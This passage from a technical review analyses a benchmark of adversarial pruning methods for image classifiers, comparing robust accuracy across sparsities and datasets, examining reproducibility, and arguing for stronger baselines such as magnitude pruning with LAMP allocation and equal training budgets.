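PwoA accounts for much of that spread. It almost ties with HARP on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, but its robust accuracy then falls from 45.35% to 28.95% as sparsity increases. HARP's stays where it was, although Piras and colleagues gave both methods the same dense network. PwoA's clean accuracy fell only from 83.29% to 76.33%, still above Flying Bird's 75.40%, so a user who checked only clean accuracy would not notice how much robustness the network had lost. One possible cause is PwoA's reliance on distillation. With very few weights left, the pruned network may no longer imitate the dense one closely enough, and PwoA does not train it directly on attacks against it.

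The two leading methods, Flying Bird and HARP, also differ in clean accuracy. On ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity, Flying Bird's robust accuracy is 0.4 points higher than HARP's (46.10% against 45.69%), but its clean accuracy is 6.0 points lower (77.42% against 83.38%). Most users would probably prefer HARP's network. At 99% sparsity, HARP is ahead on both measures, by 7.7 points in clean accuracy and 3.5 in robust accuracy.

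Piras and colleagues suppose that Flying Bird and HARP do well because they optimise the share of weights that each layer keeps. Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments with HARP's separate parts support this explanation at 99% sparsity, and magnitude pruning also improved when Piras and colleagues gave it a better allocation. The ranking is much weaker evidence, because the methods differ in many other ways. Uneven allocation is evidently not enough for a good result, since MAD and the method of Li, Wang and colleagues let the share vary between layers without optimising it, and both finished below HYDRA and RADMM, which prune every layer equally.

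### Results for filters

TwinRep has the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in every test of structured pruning.

| Method | ResNet-18, 50% | ResNet-18, 75% | ResNet-18, 90% | VGG-16, 50% | VGG-16, 75% | VGG-16, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep | 45.58 | 45.21 | 44.30 | 43.13 | 42.77 | 42.14 |
| HARP | 42.73 | 42.09 | 41.59 | 40.01 | 39.14 | 35.62 |
| RADMM | 42.68 | 40.79 | 37.30 | 39.67 | 37.74 | 31.79 |
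| PwoA | 44.79 | 37.85 | 28.56 | 30.15 | 24.91 | 18.39 |

As sparsity rises from 50% to 90%, TwinRep loses only 1.3 points on ResNet-18 and 1.0 on VGG-16. On VGG-16 at 90%, it leads HARP by 6.5 points in robust accuracy and 9.8 in clean accuracy. For anyone who needs a network that runs faster on ordinary hardware, this result is more useful than the ranking for single weights, where TwinRep placed in the middle.

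The two kinds of pruning have only one sparsity level in common, 90%. At that level, HARP, RADMM and PwoA were all more robust when they removed individual weights than when they removed filters, by 3.8 to 16.8 points. Piras and colleagues attribute this to unstructured pruning being freer to choose what to remove.

Part of the gap may instead come from how Piras and colleagues measure sparsity. They define it as the share of "parameters" removed, which can mean single weights, filters, channels or kernels. If 90% structured sparsity means that 90% of the filters are gone, only about 1% of the weights remain, and the matching sparsity for single weights is 99%. The scores of RADMM and PwoA fit this reading surprisingly well. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

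| Method and network | 90% of single weights | 99% of single weights | 90% structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM, ResNet-18 | 80.54 / 43.68 | 71.17 / 37.21 | 70.53 / 37.30 |
| RADMM, VGG-16 | 74.76 / 39.92 | 57.69 / 31.30 | 58.58 / 31.79 |
| PwoA, ResNet-18 | 83.29 / 45.35 | 76.33 / 28.95 | 76.41 / 28.56 |
| PwoA, VGG-16 | 67.50 / 30.49 | 58.36 / 15.43 | 57.71 / 18.39 |
| HARP, ResNet-18 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.11 / 45.50 | 77.88 / 41.59 |
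| HARP, VGG-16 | 80.70 / 42.83 | 79.42 / 42.02 | 66.45 / 35.62 |

In all four rows for RADMM and PwoA, clean accuracy at 90% structured sparsity is within a point of clean accuracy with 99% of single weights removed. Robust accuracy is within half a point in three of those rows. These matches could be a coincidence. HARP's filter-pruned networks did worse than its networks that kept 1% of their single weights, so on either reading, structured pruning itself seems to hurt HARP. How much it hurts RADMM and PwoA will remain uncertain until someone counts the weights still in use.

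Contrary to the usual order, TwinRep's filter-pruned networks were more robust than its networks pruned by individual weights. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, the difference was 1.4 points on ResNet-18 and 0.3 on VGG-16. Structured pruning cannot have an inherent advantage at the same sparsity, because any mask that removes whole filters is also a permitted mask for individual weights. A perfect search over individual weights would therefore do at least as well. Either TwinRep's search over individual weights missed a better mask, or the difference comes from training or chance.

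### SVHN and ImageNet

On SVHN, Flying Bird had the highest robust accuracy with VGG-16 at all three sparsities (49.04%, 49.94% and 48.80%). With ResNet-18, TwinRep led at 90% and 99%, and Flying Bird led narrowly at 95%. HARP's robust accuracy on ResNet-18 fell from 45.95% at 95% sparsity to 34.42% at 99%, while its clean accuracy rose slightly. Zhao and Wressnegger had found a similar weakness in the same setting, with a score of 36.42%, so HARP's stability at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10 does not hold on every dataset.

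Piras and colleagues use SVHN only to check their conclusions from CIFAR-10, with good reason. They had to extend the published code of five methods to support SVHN. RADMM failed to train in nine of its twelve SVHN settings, counting both kinds of pruning, and MAD failed in four of six even after they changed its training procedure. Robust Bird is also missing one result. Some runs that produced a score look like failures too. For example, on ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, the method of Li, Wang and colleagues reached only 36.71% clean accuracy, while most other methods exceeded 84%.

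For ImageNet, Piras and colleagues compared only HARP and HYDRA, on the larger ResNet-50 architecture.

| Sparsity | HARP | HYDRA | HARP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23.35 | 21.36 | 1.99 |
| 95% | 22.88 | 19.71 | 3.17 |
| 99% | 12.56 | 10.37 | 2.19 |

HARP leads at every sparsity, which matches the order its inventors reported. But both methods lose close to half of their robust accuracy between 95% and 99% sparsity, whereas HARP lost almost nothing over the same range on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. ResNet-18 may have far more weights than it needs to sort small images into ten classes, so a high score at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10 is poor evidence of how the same method would perform on a harder task.

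### How the leader changes with perturbation size

Piras and colleagues also drew robustness curves for HYDRA, HARP and Flying Bird, which they rank as the top three methods on CIFAR-10. For each pruned network, they tuned FMN on 2,048 images with the HO-FMN procedure, then attacked the remaining images with the best settings.

HARP was the most robust of the three under small perturbations. Flying Bird usually led in a narrow range around 8/255, the size that nearly all papers use. HYDRA always led under larger perturbations. Ranking the methods only at 8/255 therefore favours Flying Bird more than ranking them at almost any other size would.

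The benchmark's main scores help to explain why the curves cross. A curve starts at clean accuracy, where the perturbation is zero, and at 8/255 it should be close to the AutoAttack score. For ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, the figures are:

| Method | No perturbation | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 83.38 | 45.40 | 37.98 |
| Flying Bird | 80.69 | 46.49 | 34.20 |
| HYDRA | 76.74 | 43.34 | 33.40 |

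HARP starts with the highest accuracy, almost seven points above HYDRA, but loses it fastest as the perturbation grows. HYDRA loses accuracy most slowly, so it is only two points behind HARP at a perturbation size of 8/255 and overtakes both other methods at some larger size. At that size, all three networks classify fewer than half of the images correctly.

The part of the curve that matters depends on how much the attacker is expected to change an image. Someone who expects only very slight changes should prefer HARP, and someone who needs some protection against larger ones might prefer HYDRA. A paper that claims its method is generally better at a given sparsity should show that the method's curve lies above the others at every perturbation size. If the curves cross, the authors should state where, and they should choose the perturbation size for their main comparison before seeing the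 results.

### How far to trust the ranking

The benchmark probably ranks MAD and RST too low. On CIFAR-10, Piras and colleagues got results about 5 points below those published for MAD and about 15 below those published for RST, and they have asked for the original networks. At 90% sparsity, 5 more points would move MAD from ninth to second on ResNet-18 and from seventh to first on VGG-16. At 99%, MAD would still be well behind HARP and Flying Bird. With 15 more points, RST would still be last on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, with about 29%.

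Such a failure may mean that the published score was too high, or that it depends on settings that the code and paper leave out. Zhao and Wressnegger also failed to reproduce MAD fully, which makes a simple mistake by Piras and colleagues less likely, but both explanations remain possible. Until someone tests the original networks, the benchmark's scores for MAD and RST are best read as the results an outsider gets from the public code.

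The other main weakness is that the tables give one score per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. Random variation appears to be large in some settings. On SVHN with ResNet-18, Flying Bird scored 39.81% at 90% sparsity and 47.43% at 95%. Halving the number of remaining weights is unlikely to have added 7.6 points, even though pruning can reduce overfitting. TwinRep's filter-pruned ResNet-18 scored 37.33% on SVHN at 50% sparsity and 45.28% at 75%. The lower score in each pair probably comes from an unlucky run, but one run per setting is not enough to confirm this.

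In the 2025 paper on S2AP, Piras and colleagues retrained HARP and HYDRA as baselines, which allows a more direct check. They used the same architectures, sparsities and attack, and this time reported standard deviations. The table compares robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the two evaluations.

| Network and sparsity | HARP, benchmark | HARP, 2025 | HYDRA, benchmark | HYDRA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
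| ResNet-18, 90% | 45.40 | 49.47 | 43.34 | 46.76 |
| ResNet-18, 95% | 45.69 | 48.29 | 42.45 | 42.95 |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 45.50 | 42.24 | 38.80 | 36.10 |
| VGG-16, 90% | 42.83 | 45.53 | 43.81 | 43.07 |
| VGG-16, 95% | 41.21 | 44.74 | 42.61 | 40.75 |
| VGG-16, 99% | 42.02 | 41.38 | 35.56 | 33.24 |

The scores changed by up to 4.1 points. HARP's standard deviations in 2025 were all below one point, so most of its changes are too large to be ordinary variation between runs. Training is the most likely cause, since the 2025 paper used the same 100 passes of pretraining and 100 of fine-tuning with TRADES for both methods.

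One of the benchmark's most striking results was that HARP's ResNet-18 was as robust at 99% sparsity as at 90%. In 2025, it lost 7.2 points over the same range. On VGG-16, HYDRA led HARP in the benchmark by 1.0 points at 90% sparsity and 1.4 at 95%, but in 2025 it trailed by 2.5 and 4.0.

HARP's large advantage at 99% sparsity held up. It led HYDRA by 6.7 points on ResNet-18 and 6.5 on VGG-16 in the benchmark, and by 6.1 and 8.1 in the 2025 S2AP paper. Two of HARP's inventors worked on the S2AP paper, so a repetition by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence. The S2AP paper does not include Flying Bird, so it provides no similar check on that method. Flying Bird's 1.1-point leads over HARP at 90% sparsity are smaller than most of the changes in the table and should count as ties.

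### The leaderboard and later papers

The journal version of the survey, published in *Pattern Recognition* in May 2025, has the same scores as the 2024 preprint. New results are meant to go on a public leaderboard. To add a method, a researcher describes when and how it prunes, runs the benchmark's code on the saved networks, and submits the description and the output. Piras and colleagues then evaluate the submission before updating the ranking. They also accept better networks for methods already in the tables, which would be the simplest way to settle the cases of MAD and RST. Because the leaderboard can change, a paper that claims to beat it should give the date of the version it used.

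Two papers from 2025 follow the protocol closely. Jung and Song test their ensembles on the same datasets and architectures with AutoAttack at 8/255, and claim higher robustness than existing adversarial pruning methods. Piras and colleagues do the same for S2AP, but add 80% sparsity and a third architecture for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (WideResNet-28-4), and report the spread between runs. They also prune a vision transformer, a type of network the original benchmark does not cover, at the much lower sparsities of 20%, 40% and 60%.

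Studies with other aims tend to use their own tests, so their results can't be placed in the ranking. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) attacks networks at 80% sparsity on PACS and OfficeHome, two datasets for testing whether a network can handle new styles of image. Dangarikar and Merkel use two gradient-based attacks on a small MNIST network, at up to 80% sparsity. Unlike the benchmark, they ran every configuration five times. Accuracy under PGD was 91.2% for the dense network, 92.3% at 20% sparsity, 91.3% at 40% and 92.3% at 60%, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.5 points. From a single run of each, a reader might have concluded that pruning 20% or 60% of the weights improves robustness and pruning 40% does not.

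## Adding the simple baseline: magnitude pruning with adversarial fine-tuning

The benchmark compares ten methods with each other, but even the best of them could be no better than deleting the smallest weights. Piras and colleagues found that papers proposing an elaborate pruning criterion rarely compared it with a simple one. They ran that comparison for pruning individual weights on CIFAR-10 and concluded that simple methods can often beat complex ones, though their results support a narrower claim.

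### The procedure

The baseline has four steps:

1. Train the dense network adversarially, or use the saved dense network that the rival method starts from.
2. Rank the weights by absolute value and set the smallest to zero until the network reaches the target sparsity.
3. Hold the zeros fixed and fine-tune the remaining weights adversarially, with the same data, loss and number of passes as the rival method.
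4. Attack the result with AutoAttack.

Sehwag and colleagues compared magnitude pruning with HYDRA on CIFAR-10. They trained the magnitude-pruned networks for 100 passes through the data before pruning and 100 after. The HYDRA networks got the same training, plus 20 passes to learn the method's scores.

Step 2 doesn't specify how much to prune from each layer. Sehwag and colleagues removed the same fraction of weights from every layer to stop their algorithm from pruning mainly the fully connected layers. This was reasonable, but it weakens magnitude pruning considerably at high sparsity.

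### Why equal shares are a handicap

Pruning the same share of every layer does the most damage to small layers. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters with 27 weights each, or 1,728 weights. At 99% sparsity it keeps 17 of them, so at least 47 of the 64 filters are empty, and the rest of the network receives information about the image only through the few that are left. Leaving this layer unpruned would add 1,711 weights, about 1% of the 153,000 that the whole network keeps.

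BCS-P can prune layers unequally, but Zhao and Wressnegger found that it ended up pruning nearly the same share of each. At 99.9% sparsity, it kept only two of the 1,728 weights in VGG-16's first layer, and the network did no better than guessing. When they started BCS-P from a better allocation, accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 10.0% to 30.3% on VGG-16 and from 12.8% to 35.2% on ResNet-18.

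### How LAMP sets the shares

The better allocation came from LAMP, short for layer-adaptive magnitude-based pruning. Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive Sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, designed it for ordinary networks. LAMP gives each weight w_j a score that compares it with the weights of its own layer that are at least as large:

$$\text{LAMP}(w_j) = \frac{w_j^2}{\sum_{i:\,|w_i| \ge |w_j|} w_i^2}$$

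The sum includes w_j itself. If several weights are equal, LAMP puts them in an arbitrary order and counts only the weight itself and those after it. It then removes the weights with the lowest scores in the whole network.

Suppose a network has two layers, with weights (1, 2, 5) and (1, 1, 1), and two of the six weights have to go.

| Layer | Weight | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 / (1 + 4 + 25) | 0.03 |
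| First | 2 | 4 / (4 + 25) | 0.14 |
| First | 5 | 25 / 25 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 / (1 + 1 + 1) | 0.33 |
| Second | 1 | 1 / (1 + 1) | 0.50 |
| Second | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 |

LAMP removes the 1 and the 2 from the first layer and nothing from the second. Pruning an equal share of each layer removes one weight from each. Ranking all six weights by plain magnitude removes two of the four 1s and keeps the 2.

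LAMP's choice makes sense if we judge pruning by the fraction of each layer's total squared weight it removes. The first layer's squared weights add up to 30, and LAMP removes 5 of that, or 17%. Pruning the layers in equal shares removes only 3% of the first layer's total but 33% of the second's.

Lee and colleagues arrived at the score through a limit on how far pruning can change the network's output. If W_i holds the weights of layer i, W̃_i is the pruned version, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares, then for a network f with d layers and any input x of length at most 1

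$$\|f(x) - f_{\text{pruned}}(x)\| \;\le\; \frac{\|W_i - \widetilde{W}_i\|}{\|W_i\|} \prod_{j=1}^{d} \|W_j\|$$

The product is the same whichever layer is pruned, so only the fraction matters. LAMP removes the weight that adds least to this fraction, then recalculates without it, which is why the sum leaves out smaller weights. The limit holds for both clean and adversarial inputs, but it is very loose in a deep network and ignores fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues call the link to accuracy after retraining speculation, and LAMP's results in practice are better evidence for the method.

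Within a layer, LAMP removes smaller weights before larger ones, so it is still magnitude pruning and differs only in how it allocates sparsity across layers. The largest weight in every layer scores 1, so LAMP never removes an entire layer. It has no settings to tune and adds little computation beyond sorting the weights.

In tests with ordinary training, LAMP beat equal shares, plain ranking across the network and two other allocation rules on several architectures and datasets. Lee and colleagues also pruned VGG-16 until about 1.15% of its weights remained, either in one step or in many rounds with retraining between them. Pruning gradually instead of in one step raised accuracy by 41.6 points with equal shares, but by only 1.1 points with LAMP. Pruning in one step with equal shares, as in HYDRA's main comparison, is therefore a particularly weak form of magnitude pruning at extreme sparsity.

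### The survey's test

Piras and colleagues tried magnitude pruning with equal shares and with LAMP on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Network and allocation | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, equal shares | 39.69 | 37.57 | 30.04 |
| ResNet-18, LAMP | 42.19 | 39.94 | 36.98 |
| VGG-16, equal shares | 35.54 | 32.47 | 27.52 |
| VGG-16, LAMP | 40.12 | 37.81 | 33.07 |

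LAMP improved every score by 2.4 to 6.9 points. These gains are larger than most differences between neighbouring methods in the benchmark, and LAMP required no new training procedure or learned scores.

We can check whether simple methods "often" win by counting. The benchmark has 60 results for pruning individual weights on CIFAR-10, from ten methods in six settings (two architectures at three sparsities). Each score has a standard error of about half a point, so the last column counts only leads of more than one point.

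| Method | Beaten by equal shares | Beaten by LAMP | Beaten by LAMP by over 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| RST | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| MAD | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues' method | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| PwoA | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| RADMM | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| TwinRep | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| HYDRA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust Bird | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HARP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flying Bird | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 of 60 | 23 of 60 | 16 of 60 |

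LAMP beats 23 of the 60 results. Eleven of these wins are against MAD and RST, whose published scores Piras and colleagues could not reproduce. Without those two methods, LAMP wins 12 of 48 comparisons, seven of them by more than a point. Four of those seven are against PwoA, in settings where its pruning had removed 32% to 66% of the dense network's robust accuracy.

Leaving out MAD and RST may undercount LAMP's wins. If MAD's scores are raised by 5 points and RST's by 15, the amounts that the survey reports as missing, LAMP still beats MAD twice and RST four times, for a total of 18 wins.

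The claim therefore holds for the weaker half of the methods. A researcher who picked a published method without checking the benchmark could easily choose one that performs worse than magnitude pruning and LAMP. But LAMP never beats HYDRA, HARP, Robust Bird or Flying Bird in 24 comparisons, although it comes within 0.1 points of Robust Bird on ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity.

### How much of HYDRA's lead is left

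HYDRA is the most useful comparison because it was designed to replace magnitude as the pruning criterion. The next table shows HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning with equal shares in the survey, how much of that lead LAMP removes, and how much remains.

| Network and sparsity | HYDRA's lead over equal shares | Closed by LAMP | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 90% | 3.65 | 2.50 | 1.15 |
| ResNet-18, 95% | 4.88 | 2.37 | 2.51 |
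| ResNet-18, 99% | 8.76 | 6.94 | 1.82 |
| VGG-16, 90% | 8.27 | 4.58 | 3.69 |
| VGG-16, 95% | 10.14 | 5.34 | 4.80 |
| VGG-16, 99% | 8.04 | 5.55 | 2.49 |

LAMP, which keeps magnitude as the criterion and changes only the allocation, closes between 49% and 79% of the gap, and 62% of it when all six settings are added up. HYDRA's lead over the equal-share baseline must come from its criterion, its training or chance, because HYDRA also prunes every layer equally.

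The remaining 1.2 to 4.8 points can safely be attributed to the learned criterion only if the baseline was trained as well as HYDRA, and there are reasons to doubt that it was. The survey does not report how Piras and colleagues trained the magnitude-pruned networks, for how long, or from which dense network. Their results table does not list the attack either, although it was presumably AutoAttack, as in the rest of the benchmark.

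The survey's results can be checked against HYDRA's original comparison on VGG-16, in which both methods started from the same dense network. Sehwag and colleagues reported that HYDRA led magnitude pruning by 1.8, 3.5 and 7.6 points at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity. In the survey, it led by 8.3, 10.1 and 8.0 points. The two evaluations nearly agree at 99%, but the survey's gap is more than six points wider at the lower sparsities. Sehwag and colleagues used PGD and extra training images, either of which might explain some of the difference. Still, magnitude pruning came much closer to HYDRA at 90% and 95% in their evaluation, and they had no reason to favour it.

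The results for Flying Bird show a similar discrepancy. Chen and colleagues compared it with one-shot magnitude pruning that ranked weights across the whole network, without LAMP. At 90% sparsity under twenty-step PGD, Flying Bird led by 1.7 points on ResNet-18 and 0.6 on VGG-16. In the survey, it leads even the LAMP version by 4.3 and 3.8 points. The most likely explanation for both discrepancies is that the survey's baseline was undertrained. If so, the baseline's 23 wins understate how well magnitude pruning can perform.

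### Allocation against criterion

Zhao and Wressnegger's test is better controlled because they gave RADMM and HYDRA new allocations while keeping the same adversarially trained dense networks. RADMM is closer than HYDRA to the simple baseline, since it shrinks the less useful weights during a stage of training and then removes the smallest ones. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD at 99% sparsity.

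| Method | ResNet-18, equal shares | ResNet-18, LAMP | VGG-16, equal shares | VGG-16, LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 42.3 | 48.3 | 37.5 | 46.4 |
| HYDRA | 45.8 | 50.1 | 41.5 | 48.0 |

With equal shares, HYDRA leads RADMM by 3.5 points on ResNet-18 and 3.9 on VGG-16. When both use LAMP, its lead shrinks to 1.8 and 1.6 points. But RADMM with LAMP beats HYDRA with equal shares on both networks, by 2.4 and 4.9 points. Either method could therefore have come out ahead in a paper that used an uneven allocation only for its own method.

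HYDRA with LAMP even comes close to HARP, which learns its shares from the adversarial loss. HARP scored 50.4% and 48.7% in the same two settings, only 0.3 and 0.8 points higher. Learning the shares helps more at 99.9% sparsity, where HARP led by 3.5 points on ResNet-18 and 1.4 on VGG-16.

The separate tests of HARP's two parts fit this pattern. Across two architectures and three kinds of adversarial training, learned shares alone did better than learned scores alone in five of six comparisons at 99% sparsity. The exception was ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, where learned scores did better by 1.2 points. At 99.9%, learned scores did better in all four usable comparisons. The other two entries repeat the 99% figures, apparently by mistake.

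Allocation thus seems to matter more than the criterion up to about 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, and less beyond that. When only one weight in a thousand is left, keeping the wrong weights does a lot of harm in any layer.

LAMP does not help everywhere. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it lowered HYDRA's accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.8% to 17.0% at 90% sparsity and from 10.0% to 7.8% at 99%. ERK, another ready-made rule, lowered it almost as much. Zhao and Wressnegger note that both rules spread the surviving weights fairly evenly over the layers, while HARP keeps more of them in the early layers and the last one. On a large dataset, a baseline with LAMP could be weaker than one that prunes the same share of each layer, so a fair comparison should include both.

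### Random masks

A random mask is an even simpler baseline than magnitude pruning, and a criterion that can't beat it is no use for choosing weights. Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of random mask under adversarial training. One removes weights at random from the whole network, which takes about the same share from every layer. The other sets each layer's share with a formula called Ideal Gas Quotas, then removes weights at random within the layer. The formula is based on an analogy with physics and doesn't use the values of the weights. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD, at each network's best checkpoint.

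| Mask | ResNet-18, 80% | ResNet-18, 90% | ResNet-18, 95% | VGG-16, 80% | VGG-16, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal shares | 49.32 | 47.09 | 45.64 | 46.14 | 44.33 |
| Random, calculated shares | 51.12 | 49.74 | 48.82 | 48.57 | 47.79 |
| One-shot magnitude | 50.16 | 49.31 | 47.08 | 47.90 | 47.84 |
| Robust Bird | 50.18 | 49.09 | 47.53 | 47.69 | 47.09 |
| Flying Bird | 51.62 | 50.97 | 49.62 | 48.43 | 48.45 |

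Calculated shares improved the random masks by 1.8 to 3.5 points. This is the clearest evidence that allocation matters for robustness, because neither kind of mask uses information about individual weights.

With these shares, the random masks beat Robust Bird in all five settings. They beat one-shot magnitude pruning in four and tie with it in the fifth. Flying Bird, which leads the survey's ranking at 90% and 95% sparsity, is at most 1.2 points ahead of the random masks and slightly behind them on VGG-16 at 80%. Flying Bird starts from a random mask with the same calculated shares, so it may have much of its advantage over other methods before it moves any connections.

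Chen and colleagues varied that starting point for Flying Bird+. It reached 49.1% with equal shares and between 50.6% and 51.3% with five other allocations. Moving connections during training evidently did not make up for a poor initial allocation.

The calculated shares keep more weights in layers where each weight is used many times, so at 90% sparsity on ResNet-18 they require 1.8 times as much computation per image as equal shares. Some of the improvement may come from that extra computation.

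Without a good allocation, a random mask has little advantage over a small dense network. On ResNet-18, random masks with equal shares scored within 0.4 points of a dense network with the same number of weights. Anyone who needs a small network could train the dense one instead and avoid scattered zeros.

These results do not show that a random mask would do as well in pruning after training. The randomly masked networks were trained from scratch, so they had learned nothing that the mask could remove. In the baseline with fine-tuning, the surviving weights keep their trained values, and a random mask would remove some large weights, destroying more of what the network had learned than removing the smallest ones. Results from Sehwag and colleagues give some idea of how much the trained values help. Compact VGG-16 networks trained from scratch scored 45.6%, 42.3% and 24.6% under PGD at 90%,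 95% and 99% sparsity, which is 2.1, 2.9 and 9.5 points below magnitude pruning.

The table also does not separate the effect of magnitude from the effect of allocation across layers. Ranking weights across the whole network produces its own layer shares, which may be worse than the calculated ones. Isolating the contribution of magnitude would require a comparison with a random mask that has exactly the same layer shares.

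### The case for learned criteria

Those who favour learned criteria can still argue that allocation and criterion are separate improvements, so a good method should have both. Zhao and Wressnegger's results support this argument. HYDRA stayed ahead of RADMM when both used LAMP, and adding learned scores to HARP's learned shares raised accuracy under PGD from 46.6% to 50.4% on ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity.

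Learning the scores also takes fairly little compute. Sehwag and colleagues found that five passes through the data already gave HYDRA a large gain over magnitude pruning at 99% sparsity, and that longer searches brought diminishing returns. With only a few images, however, the learned mask was hardly better than the magnitude mask it started from. The improvement began at about 5,000 images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set.

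They also tried to strengthen the baseline on ImageNet by running magnitude pruning in 20 steps instead of one, but HYDRA still did better with a single step. When they removed half of VGG-16's filters, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 51% to 34.7% with magnitude pruning and to 38.0% with HYDRA. The survey's test of LAMP covers only single weights, so it doesn't address the result for filters.

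Flying Bird is the main difficulty for this argument. It ranks weights by magnitude and learns no scores, yet it beat HYDRA in all six CIFAR-10 settings in the survey. Robust Bird and the method of Li, Wang and colleagues also rank by magnitude, but they finished in the middle and near the bottom, respectively. Methods that share this criterion are spread over almost the whole ranking, which suggests that the criterion doesn't decide the result. Flying Bird is not evidence for the simple baseline, however, because it can restore connections during training and one-shot magnitude pruning cannot.

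On CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, HYDRA beats RADMM by a little under two points when both use LAMP. This gap is the best available estimate of what a learned criterion adds. The gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than the 7.6 to 11.2 points in HYDRA's original comparison with magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. The estimate is rough because RADMM's shrinking stage makes it more than plain magnitude pruning, and because the scores come from ten-step PGD.

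### Which baselines to include

A paper proposing a new pruning criterion should report several baselines, because no single one is enough to address every objection. Each baseline needs to start from the same dense network and use the same fine-tuning as the new method.

| Baseline | What a lead over it means |
|---|---|
| Magnitude, equal shares | The method beats the usual baseline, but an uneven allocation could be the whole reason |
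| Magnitude, LAMP shares | The method is better than an improvement that costs almost nothing |
| Magnitude, the new method's own shares | The criterion picks better weights within each layer |
| Random mask, the new method's own shares | The choice of individual weights matters |

The third comparison is the most informative and one of the least compute-intensive. The researcher counts how many weights the new method kept in each layer, keeps the same number of largest-magnitude weights in that layer, and fine-tunes. The two networks then have the same sparsity, allocation and computation per image, and differ only in which weights were kept. For a method that keeps the same fraction of weights in every layer, such as HYDRA, this comparison is the same as the first baseline, so the LAMP version is also needed.

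## Giving every method the same training

A comparison of pruning criteria is fair only if every network gets the same training. Training can change robust accuracy more than the choice of pruning method does, as results in the HYDRA paper show. Sehwag and colleagues used a newer training recipe for HYDRA's main results than Ye and colleagues had used for RADMM. The dense VGG-16 scored 51.9% under PGD on CIFAR-10 with the newer recipe and 44.2% with the older one. HYDRA's main results are 5.1, 5.1 and 7.6 points higher than RADMM's at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity, but the leads shrink to 0.7, 1.1 and 3.8 points when both methods use the older recipe and the same dense network. Sehwag and colleagues ran this equal-training comparison themselves, but many papers don't include one.

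### What has to match

Six things need to be the same for every method:

1. **The dense network.** Every method should start from the same saved weights. Two networks with the same architecture can differ by several points before anyone prunes them.
2. **The training loss.** This includes the attack used in training and the share of adversarial images in each batch. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with different shares. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 11.3% when a quarter of the images were adversarial and 17.9% when half were.
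3. **The data.** If one method uses extra images, all of them should.
4. **The number of epochs.** An epoch is one pass through the training data. The count should cover dense training, pruning and fine-tuning separately.
5. **The learning-rate schedule.** The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and most schedules lower it as training goes on.
6. **The choice of checkpoint.** A paper can report the network from the end of training or the best one saved along the way, and the two can differ by more than most pruning gains.

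Some methods cannot match others on every point of training. PwoA, for example, fine-tunes by distillation, which its inventors regard as part of the method. Wang and colleagues distinguish a pruning method, the step that decides what to remove, from a pruning pipeline, which also includes the training before and after. Comparing PwoA with HYDRA as published therefore compares pipelines. To test only PwoA's mask, a researcher would have to fine-tune it in the same way as HYDRA's.

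### What happened in ordinary pruning

Unequal training misled researchers in ordinary pruning for years. The simple filter-pruning method that Wang and colleagues retested dates from 2017, and its inventors fine-tuned on ImageNet with a learning rate of 0.001. Many later papers used a larger rate, such as 0.01, which gives much better results for any pruning method.

With a better schedule and 90 epochs of fine-tuning, the old method reached 75.24% accuracy with a ResNet-50 that needed 2.31 times less computation. Two methods from 2021 had reported 75.16% and 75.36% at the same speedup. At this setting, four years of new criteria had brought almost no gain over the old method once it was properly trained. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of the learning rate to trainability, which is how easily further training can improve a pruned network.

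The learning rate also affects whether pruning a large network works better than training a small one from scratch. Two earlier studies had found that training from scratch does just as well, which would make filter pruning pointless when the layer sizes are fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues found that this mostly holds when the pruned network is fine-tuned with a small learning rate, but not with a larger one.

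They rank the usual comparison setups in four levels of strictness and recommend the third or fourth. The second level matches only the dense network. Blalock and colleagues responded to the same confusion by creating ShrinkBench, an open-source framework for testing pruning methods under standard conditions. But a shared test alone would not have corrected the 2017 method's low score, because the fault was in its fine-tuning. The adversarial pruning benchmark has the same limitation.

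### Counting the training budget

The table gives the CIFAR-10 budgets, in epochs, from the comparisons by Sehwag and colleagues. They state RADMM's pruning budget directly, and its other two entries follow from their estimate that RADMM takes 1.36 times as long as HYDRA overall.

| Method | Dense training | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
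| HYDRA | 100 | 20 | 100 | 220 |
| RADMM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Extra training cannot explain HYDRA's lead over RADMM, because RADMM trained for 80 more epochs. HYDRA also freezes its weights while it learns the scores, which widens the gap in weight training to 100 epochs (200 for HYDRA and 300 for RADMM).

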